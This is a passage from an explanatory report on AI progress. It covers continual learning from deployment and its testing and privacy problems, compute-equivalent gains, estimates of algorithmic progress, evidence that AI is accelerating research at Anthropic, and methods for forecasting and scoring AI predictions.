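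Private information is also hard to remove from weights. If a model was trained on an employee's salary, it may still store the figure after it stops answering questions about it, as the leftover probability in the experiment with invented facts suggests. O'Neill and colleagues cite other work in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's internal activity or by rephrasing the question. Keeping each customer's low-rank weights in a separate file would help because the company could delete the whole file, though it would also lose everything else the model had learned in that file.

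### Can testing keep up?

Developers test a model's abilities and safety before release. If the weights change afterwards, those results are for an earlier version of the model. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites evidence that training on a series of new tasks can weaken general ability, instruction-following and safety behaviour. An update meant to teach bookkeeping could therefore make a model more willing to help with fraud, even if no training example mentioned fraud.

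One answer is to update the model in stages. The developer trains a candidate version, tests it, releases it to a few users, and returns to the old version if something goes wrong. Datawizz advertises tests before each release, removal of sensitive data and gradual rollout. An unsigned news summary, *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, reports that Cursor also tests each version before release. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* notes that separate training runs let a company record which data went into each version and approve or reject it.

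Frequent updates leave little time to test each version. Updating a model every five hours produces about 1,750 versions a year. Automated tests can run on all of them, but a team of experts can't spend two weeks attacking each one. Private weekly updates for each of 1,000 customers would produce 52,000 versions a year.

Tests that compare each version only with the previous one can also miss small losses. On a test of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If each update lowered accuracy by 0.01 points, no single comparison would reveal the loss, but after 1,750 updates accuracy would have fallen by 17.5 points. Developers should therefore keep comparing new versions with the original release.

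Liu and colleagues found a loss of this kind in models whose weights had been rounded to 16 possible values to save memory. They stored new knowledge in the gaps between those values. If the released weight is 0.10 and everything from 0.05 to 0.15 rounds to it, an update can move the weight to 0.13 and rounding will still recover 0.10. The update is a separate file that the developer can subtract to restore the release exactly. When the gaps fill up, the developer rounds the updated weights to new values and issues a new major version.

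Each major version changed general test scores by an amount that chance could explain, but over five versions the average loss was 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.24. Updates between major versions could do more damage. An eight-billion-weight model trained on six tasks in sequence lost 13.7 points on one test of everyday reasoning.

The model in that sequence kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each task, but it became worse at learning new ones. Its score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last, and a second run showed a similar fall.

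Being able to restore the released version is a safety advantage, but it doesn't make the old tests apply to the updated model, as Liu and colleagues say. A hospital could return to the approved version within minutes of finding a problem, but it would have to test the updated version to find one.

Keeping the weights fixed also has drawbacks. Snowflake cites a study of machine-learning models in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data, because the models were not updated as the world changed. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that these systems will perform worse than they could for as long as they ignore the feedback they already receive. Language models can get many new facts from notes and search, so the case for updating their weights is strongest for skills that notes fail to improve.

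### A trial at frontier scale

The models in these comparisons have between 4 billion and 32 billion weights, and there is conflicting evidence on how forgetting changes with size. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites an experiment in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights. Liu and colleagues found that a 27-billion-weight model lost less of its general ability to predict text than a 1.7-billion-weight one when both recalled about a quarter of the new facts. But the two models had different designs, and the result for the larger one came from a single run. Frontier models are also better than these models at using their context, which could make weight updates less necessary.

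A convincing trial would put copies of one frontier model to work in perhaps 100 companies for six months. In half of them, chosen at random, the model would have fixed weights and the best available note-taking and search tools. In the other half, it would have the same tools and also update its weights from each day's work. Every task would be real and happen only once, so the model couldn't practise on repeats. Each month, people who knew the jobs would grade both groups on new tasks without knowing which group had done them.

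The researchers would also remove the notes and the weight updates separately to see which was responsible for the improvement. Halfway through, each company would change one of its rules. With the companies' consent, the researchers would plant a harmless false rule and later ask the developer to remove it without losing anything else the model had learned.

A test for forgetting would compare each learning model with the original release on mathematics, languages, safety and other subjects outside its job. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 79%, the test would need about 25,000 questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same ones. The Qwen3-4B experiment used 100 questions, which was enough only because the drop was so large.

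If the learning models kept improving after the others levelled off, and lost less than a point on other tasks, the result would show that weight updates add something notes can't and that developers can control the damage to old skills. If the models with fixed weights did as well for all six months, most companies would have little reason to accept the extra testing and privacy risks. The learning models might also do better at work but lose several points on everything else. Developers could then still sell them as specialists, but each customer would need a second, unchanged model for other work.

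## How much would one advance add, and how fast do advances arrive?

The experiments on memory, self-correction, evaluators and weight updates all used different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers often express an improvement as the extra computing power that would have produced the same result. This measure works well for some advances but fails for others, including some of the four that experts expect.

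### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an advance is the factor by which a developer without it would have to increase training compute to do equally well. In the simplest case, an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a certain average error in pretraining has a gain of 2 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024).

Suppose that with the old training method, a model's score on some test is:

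score = 70 − 20 / C^0.3

Here C is the training compute, measured as a multiple of today's largest run, so today's model has C = 1 and scores 50. A new method with the same compute scores 60. The old method would reach 60 when C^0.3 = 2, or C is about 10, so the new method has a gain of about 10. If the new method scored 69 instead, C^0.3 would have to be 20 and the gain would be about 22,000. If it scored 71, the gain would be undefined, because the old method never reaches 70 however much compute it gets.

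An advance that makes a new kind of task possible is like the score of 71. A model wouldn't learn the accountant's correction from ten times as much pretraining, because the correction isn't in the pretraining text. A method that let models store memories would have no finite gain on the long-term memory part of the test in *A Definition of AGI*, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The same method might have a gain of 1, meaning no benefit, on a set of short mathematics problems. A compute-equivalent gain therefore means little unless the test is named.

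It also doesn't count the compute needed to run the model. If an advance makes a model write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, its gain in training compute could be large even though every answer takes much more compute to produce.

### Reasoning training as a reference case

Khoja and Hiscott expect long-term memory to need a breakthrough about as big as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models. Those models came out in September 2024, so there is now some evidence of how much an advance of that size adds.

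The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, and according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 135.9 about twelve weeks later, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

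| Rate used for comparison | Expected rise in twelve weeks | Rise beyond that | Time that the extra rise would normally take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 1.8 points | 4.1 points | About six months |
| 15 points a year | 3.5 points | 2.4 points | About two months |

By this measure, the first reasoning model was two to six months ahead of schedule, which seems small for a breakthrough, but developers then put much more compute into the method. From September 2024, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gained 6, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, the gap widens by 8 points in a year, more than the initial jump. The first product to use an advance may show only a small part of its value.

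The comparison can't prove that reasoning training caused the faster progress. Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and says only that it "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, which fits the release better. The April date is uncertain because the method assumes that the pace changed at a single moment, and Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

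The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, runs from 133.0 to 138.0, a range almost as wide as the jump. The non-reasoning models also aren't a proper control group. Once developers saw that reasoning training worked, they had good reason to put their best data and largest budgets into reasoning models, so some of the 8-point difference probably comes from better data and larger budgets.

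Epoch AI also fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, and Epoch thinks reasoning models seem to have driven it. Seeing the acceleration in three measures makes it less likely that one odd benchmark produced it, but all the measures track models from the same few companies, which changed many things at once.

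A point on the index may not always represent the same gain in capability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Likewise, if memory "would add six points", the size of the real gain could depend on the model's starting score. The benchmarks in the index also mostly don't test what a model has learned over months of work, so a model could gain the ability to learn this way and raise its score only slightly.

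### Three estimates of yearly progress

Researchers have estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Their estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to as much as 60.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* compares how well 103 transformers and 127 models of older types predict text, and separates the effect of more compute from the effect of a later date. Over nine years, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach the same accuracy by a factor of about 20,000, or about 3 per year. This estimate counts only gains in pretraining efficiency, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and most of what turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

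Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress from models' abilities on many tests, so it includes gains from training after pretraining. Its estimate is about 6× a year, with a range of 1× (no progress) to 50×. The estimate depends on knowing how much compute each model used, which leading developers rarely publish.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A later developer can catch up by training a small model on a stronger model's answers, which is much easier than reaching that level for the first time. The estimate therefore helps predict when a model trained with much less compute will match today's best one, but it probably overstates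 how quickly algorithms advance the frontier.

How large an advance looks depends on which estimate of yearly progress it is compared with. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A gain of 7.2 equals about 22 months of progress at 3x a year, 13 months at 6x, and six to nine months at 16x to 60x. The 22-month figure is the fairest because it uses the same kind of measurement for the transformer and the yearly rate.

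### A few large advances or many small ones?

If the estimate of the transformer's gain is right, the transformer accounts for about 20% of nine years of algorithmic progress. Progress did not clearly slow after it appeared. This suggests that algorithmic progress consists of a long series of smaller improvements, with an occasional large one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by contrast, estimates that two changes could account for most progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other was rebalancing model size and the amount of training text after DeepMind's Chinchilla research. Both changes help large models more than small ones.

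A short calculation shows how an advance can become more valuable with no further invention. Suppose the reducible part of a model's error falls as C^−a with the old design and as C^−b with the new one. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the gain is:

G = constant × C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 10% larger than a, the gain G grows with compute C as C^0.1. An experiment with 100,000 times less compute than a frontier run would therefore show only about a third of the gain at frontier scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, G would rise by about 15% a year even if nobody had a new idea, and a researcher who looked only at dates would mistake this for steady algorithmic progress.

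*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates one average gain from the transformer across models of many sizes, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lets the gain grow with compute. The second paper's conclusion about the largest models depends on extrapolation, so the share of progress due to two advances is uncertain. But the possibility that a method's gain may grow with compute is a good reason not to judge it only by small experiments, such as those on learning from deployment.

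On this account, there were three large advances in seven years: transformers in 2017, the Chinchilla rebalancing in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. That is a small sample for estimating how often to expect another, and it was chosen by people who already knew which ideas had worked. If progress depends heavily on a few such advances, it will be less regular than a yearly rate suggests.

*Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, surveyed methods for improving algorithms, including how better ones had emerged in older fields such as numerical analysis. It identified two promising routes to the next large advances. Developers could improve the training data, by generating artificial data or pruning existing data. They could also find designs that learn more from each example or need less computing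 than transformers.

Price and colleagues describe three futures:

| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Developers run short of useful data | Small, specialised systems dominate |
| Developers get more data, but algorithms can't use it well | Work on large models continues, but small systems still dominate |
| Data is plentiful and algorithms use it efficiently | Ever-larger models remain important |

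The market in late 2026 looks most like the third, since large general-purpose models still lead. The April 2025 survey treats data mainly as something developers collect or generate before release. Two expected advances would change that. A good evaluator model could pick out the artificial examples worth training on, and learning from deployment would turn everyday work into a new source of data.

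### Is AI already bringing advances sooner?

AI now does much of the work of developing AI, so past rates of progress could underestimate future progress. Anthropic divided this work into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person then approves the result. The share of work Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's monthly figures, which Globaia reproduces. Claude had not fully automated any of the tasks.

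That rise is fast, but by itself it implies a limited speed-up. If the 26% had previously taken 26% of staff time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come from tasks where Claude only assists people.

Anthropic's code output points to a larger effect. In a METR note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing about eight times as much code. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and each project still needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects. The eightfold increase therefore means that the mix has changed or that much of the new code is less valuable. Under one set of assumptions about easy-to-write, low-priority code, Kwa calculated that researchers were 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive.

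Kwa listed several reasons why this estimate could be too high. AI may write longer code to do the same job, and researchers may produce code that adds little to their research because they enjoy producing it. Others at METR disagreed with his model. Overall progress should also rise by less than researchers' productivity, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Researchers could therefore be twice as productive even though Anthropic put its overall speed-up at "well short of" two.

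Staff's own estimates are even harder to interpret. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. By autumn, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These answers came from informal Slack polls and interviews. If they were accurate, most of the extra work must have added little to the company's progress, because METR estimated that the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before.

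The best evidence of faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and included models the company had not released. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This supersedes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion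 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

Evidence from the rest of the industry is weaker. When METR added other companies' models to its analysis, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. The lower figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and spent the next year catching up. It could be too low if other companies had tuned their older models more closely to these benchmarks. Up to September 2026, Epoch AI's index for the whole industry was rising at a steady 14 points a year. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, about 20 points above Epoch's score for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. That rise is also about 1.4 times the trend, but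 much of it comes from a single new model, and Epoch adjusts old scores whenever it refits the index.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data supports the opposite conclusion. Naam used little Anthropic data, since the company hasn't released comparable figures, and METR studied only Anthropic. Naam and METR could each be right about the company they examined.

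METR also explains how it could be wrong. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. Few outsiders can tell which of these is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the report's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

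A doubling at Anthropic on well-specified tasks now seems more likely than not. There isn't yet good evidence for a sustained doubling across the industry. Even at Anthropic, about a year of data is too little to tell whether this is a single jump, perhaps due to one unusually large training run, or a process that keeps speeding up.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes a process in which a more capable model adds to the total research effort, which produces a still more capable model. He asks whether this would keep accelerating with no increase in computing power. If every point gained on the index led to another half point through better research, the total gain would be two points and the process would level off. If it led to more than one further point, each round would add more than the last until something else ran out. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck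 in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its assessment of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### What faster research would mean for the four advances

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. This matches 2^0.8, the speedup if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale. If every part of research sped up by that much and the pace stayed constant, an advance that would have taken three years would arrive in about 21 months.

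But AI doesn't speed up every part of research equally. In Epoch AI's ratings, as Globaia reports them, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on and how to divide the computing power. Suppose researchers need 12 months to find the right idea and 12 to build and test it. If AI makes the search for ideas 1.2 times as fast and the building and testing four times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to 13. If finding the idea takes 21 of the 24 months, the same speedups reduce the total only to about 18.

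Automated AI research should help most with advances that mainly need engineering. Better compaction and attention that uses less compute are probably among these, because a developer can generate many variants and test them automatically. Learning from deployment will gain less if it needs a new idea, as Patel once thought. METR found that AI models were poor at designing new evaluations, which suggests that evaluators for work without an answer key may still depend heavily on people.

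Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. To find out whether a model keeps improving over six months in a real job, researchers have to wait six months, however quickly they wrote its code. They can speed up simulated jobs, but then they have to show that success in the simulation carries over to real work.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in Patel's September discussion that models' weaknesses, including poor judgment and an inability to check themselves well enough, hold back research. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. If he is right, self-correction and good evaluators would bring the other advances closer by making AI more useful in research.

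### Why the gains don't add up

Suppose a six-week project succeeds only if the model both remembers its early decisions and repairs its early mistakes. If it has an independent 50% chance of doing each, it completes 25% of such projects. Raising either chance to 90% increases this to 45%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Raising both increases it to 81%, a gain of 56 points. The combined gain is larger than the 40-point sum of the separate gains because each advance prevents some failures that would have wasted the other's benefit.

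Other advances partly replace each other. If the accountant's model can recall the April rule from a note 80% of the time and from its weights 70% of the time, having both gives at most 94% if the failures are independent. Adding weight updates to the notes therefore gains at most 14 points. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows the same overlap on real agent tasks. Records in the context window raised success by 20.6 points and weight updates raised it by 8.2. Together they raised it by 22.8 points, rather than the 28.8 expected if the gains added up.

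Self-correction and a separate evaluator could overlap in the same way. If each catches 70% of errors, together they catch 91% when their misses are independent, and fewer when they tend to miss the same errors. An evaluator can also provide the signal that trains a model to correct itself, so it could be valuable during training and less necessary once the model is in use.

Some combinations of advances could do harm. A model that learns from deployment needs an evaluator to decide which experiences to learn from. A good evaluator would let it learn from thousands of jobs that nobody has time to grade. But if the evaluator scores answers higher for sounding confident and polished, the model would be trained every day to sound that way, and might end up worse than a model that didn't learn from deployment.

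Compute-equivalent gains also have this problem. Multiplying a gain of 3 from one advance by a gain of 4 from another to get 12 is correct only if each advance helps as much with the other as without it. The product would be too high for two forms of memory that store the same facts, and too low for memory and self-correction in the six-week project.

A developer could measure these effects by testing all 16 combinations of the four advances, with each one switched on or off. Every version of the model would get the same long jobs and the same total amount of computing for training and use, since a version with all four advances might otherwise win just by using more. Testing 16 frontier models would be very expensive, so a developer would probably start with pairs. Memory and self-correction would be a good pair because each limits the other on long projects. Notes and weight updates would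 be another, because companies need to know whether weight updates still add much once the notes are good.

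## How are these advances forecast, and how accurate are the forecasts?

Past rates of progress don't show when a particular advance, such as learning from deployment, will reach released models. To estimate that, people interview experts, run surveys, publish forecasting questions that anyone can answer, extrapolate trends, write scenarios and ask language models.

### Interviews and surveys

Expert interviews are better for identifying which abilities models lack than for predicting when models will gain them. More than 50 experts contributed to the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Their estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. The choice of experts also affects the forecasts. AISI, for example, chose to interview mostly people who expect scaling to be enough.

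Survey forecasts depend on the questions asked. According to the UK government, surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates ranging from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but they are hard to compare because they define it differently. AI researchers may also have no particular skill at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also surveys superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. FRI runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

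In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose each expert's forecast of a date has a standard deviation of five years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of five years. The standard deviation for the whole panel is then √(5² + 5²), or about seven years, a spread that the median date alone doesn't show.

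Wording can also change what a survey measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported a 28% chance of slow AI progress, but respondents had been asked what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the slow scenario as the best match to reality. Someone who is 51% sure that this share will be 30% and someone who is 99% sure would both answer 30%, so the answer isn't a probability of slow progress. A reader who objected to the reporting says the institute agreed to clarify that the figures concern the best-matching scenario.

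### Questions that anyone can answer

A forecasting platform publishes a question with a deadline and rules for settling it, then scores the probabilities people gave. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a similar open survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
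|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
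| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey. Respondents were less accurate about revenue and public opinion, which depend on much more than a model's test scores.

The 421 forecasters were an unusual group. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of the group expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Forecasters who gave later dates were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who gave earlier ones.

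Platforms also depend on rules for judging forecasts, and those rules can stop working. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so no forecast could be right or wrong. A question about "continual learning" could fail in the same way if developers changed what they meant by the term.

### Trends and scenarios

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured quantity will keep growing at its past rate. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), for instance, extended METR's trend in task length to estimate when an AI would outperform the best human programmers.

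The date forecast by extrapolating a trend can depend almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. In May 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A working month of 167 hours is about 5.75 doublings longer. Models would reach it in autumn 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 unlikely. On the faster trend, models would reach that level within weeks of the start of 2028, so the forecast could narrowly prove right or wrong.

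One bad input can make a forecast much less accurate, as an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra shows. According to Scott Alexander's review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. Her 30% figure came mainly from one paper on an easier task, where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

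A trend also doesn't show which advance will come next. METR's horizons already include the effects of reasoning training and better scaffolds, and they could keep rising even if no model learns from deployment. Conversely, Redwood's essay says that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 involve a breakthrough that breaks the trend.

A scenario adds a story about what causes events and the order in which they happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something to examine. If a story makes 20 claims, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance of being right. A scenario can therefore contain many good predictions even if it is unlikely to be right as a whole.

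Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the accuracy of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

### Language models as forecasters

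*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict research results. Its 17,429 questions are based on 4,760 results from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The main scores cover results that became public after each model's training data ended.

The six models were best at choosing which of four methods would produce a result. GPT-5.4 got 79.2% of these questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, it scored 5.04 out of 10 overall and 3.3 for matching the method that worked. On yes-or-no questions about whether a result would happen, no model got more than 52.6% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57.0%.

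The yes-or-no scores may be a poor measure of forecasting ability. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on results published before its training data ended. Many of the false statements were altered versions of real findings, so the questions may partly test whether a model knows the details of a narrow field.

Every model also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. For example, the best score on a computer-use benchmark was 79.6% in April 2026, and the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that score in May, earlier than any model had predicted. But most of the evidence on dates comes from results that had already happened, which leaves out advances that took longer than expected. Suppose half of all advances arrive a year before an unbiased forecast and the other half arrive a year after it. A test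 that included only the early ones would make an unbiased forecaster appear to predict dates a year too late.

Given the same evidence, people correctly answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about 100 AI results, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers told people to skip results they recognised, but some may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o is also an old model. Models do better on general world events. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that nearly every leading model from six months earlier beat the public's median forecast when it had tools.

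### The 2026 survey on continual learning

Few surveys ask directly about these advances, but a 2026 survey of AI safety researchers asked about continual learning. Ten people replied, one of whom didn't want their answers published. The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that undergoes lasting updates while in use, learns new capabilities efficiently from them, and doesn't catastrophically forget old ones.

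Seven people estimated the chance that such agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

Six people also estimated the chance that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners. "Transformative" meant able to do the tasks of most full-time jobs, or of jobs that together pay more than half the world's wages. Four put the chance above 50%, and three of those put it above 70%. These answers are compatible with the doubts about the next three years, because someone can think transformative AI requires continual learning and expect both to take a long time.

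Seven answers are weak evidence about the whole field. If half of all safety researchers would answer below 50% and half above, a random sample of seven would include at least five below 50% about 23% of the time. The respondents' comments are more informative. One person who gave 40% would have given about 65% if working prototypes had counted, including those kept out of wide use by cost, reliability or security. Another expected a wait of 10 to 15 years. A third thought the definition was too loose for any forecast. Two others complained that it seemed to require weight changes and so excluded a model that writes its own skill files. The organisers later adopted a definition that allows updates to notes, tools and scaffolds as well as weights.

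### Working out one forecast

A useful question has to be precise enough for people who disagree about AI to settle it the same way. For learning from deployment, it could be:

*By 31 December 2029, will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI sell a general-purpose model that updates its weights at least weekly from one customer's work, and will an independent six-month test show that it (a) completes at least 5 percentage points more of that customer's new tasks than the same model with fixed weights and equally good notes, and (b) loses no more than 1 point on a fixed set of general tests?*

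This wording excludes saved notes, laboratory demonstrations and Cursor's Composer, which learns from all its users together.

To estimate the answer, a forecaster can break it into steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some method works on mid-sized models. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it holds at frontier scale. If it holds, there is a 70% chance that it is affordable, and if it is affordable, a 60% chance that a developer releases it in time. These numbers are only illustrative:

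0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.20

There may be another route. A developer could retrain a small set of added weights for each customer every week from saved records. If this has a 15% chance of success, independent of the first route, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.15) = 0.32

Such calculations look more exact than they are. Adding 0.1 to each of the four original numbers raises their product from 0.20 to 0.35, and subtracting 0.1 from each lowers it to 0.11. The result also depends on which steps the forecaster includes, since adding enough obstacles can make almost anything look unlikely and adding enough alternative routes can make it look likely.

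The steps also affect one another. A method that works at frontier scale may be more likely to become affordable, because developers would spend heavily on making it cheaper. The 70% must therefore be the chance that a method is affordable given that it works at scale. Using the overall chance of affordability instead would probably make the product too low. The two routes may also not be independent, because privacy worries could stop the release of both. The total would stay at 20% if the second route succeeded only when the first did, and would be 35% if they never succeeded together.

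Finally, the calculation estimates the chance that a product will exist, but the answer is "yes" only if someone also publishes a six-month test and the product passes. If that had a 50% chance, the forecast would fall from 32% to 16%. Asking about the product alone would avoid this problem, but then people would argue about whether it had really learned.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

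Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The 32% forecast would score 0.10 if the event didn't happen and 0.46 if it did. A 70% forecast would score 0.49 if the event didn't happen and 0.09 if it did.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a forecaster gives a probability of p and the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. But the score on a single question depends mostly on luck. Even if 32% were exactly right, a forecaster would need about 200 independent questions of this kind to have a four-in-five chance of showing that 32% was better than 50%.

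In the AI Digest survey, the median probabilities that OpenAI would raise three of its risk ratings in 2025 were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, according to Epoch AI. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts scored 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26. The one confident mistake, the 30% forecast, raised the average enough that answering 50% every time would have done slightly better. Three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

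Prominent individuals have made some much bolder predictions. One was a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this forecast as false, which would give it a Brier score of 0.36. It also gives a grade of "mostly false" to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Musk gave no probability, so his prediction has no Brier score.

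### The UK government's 2023 list

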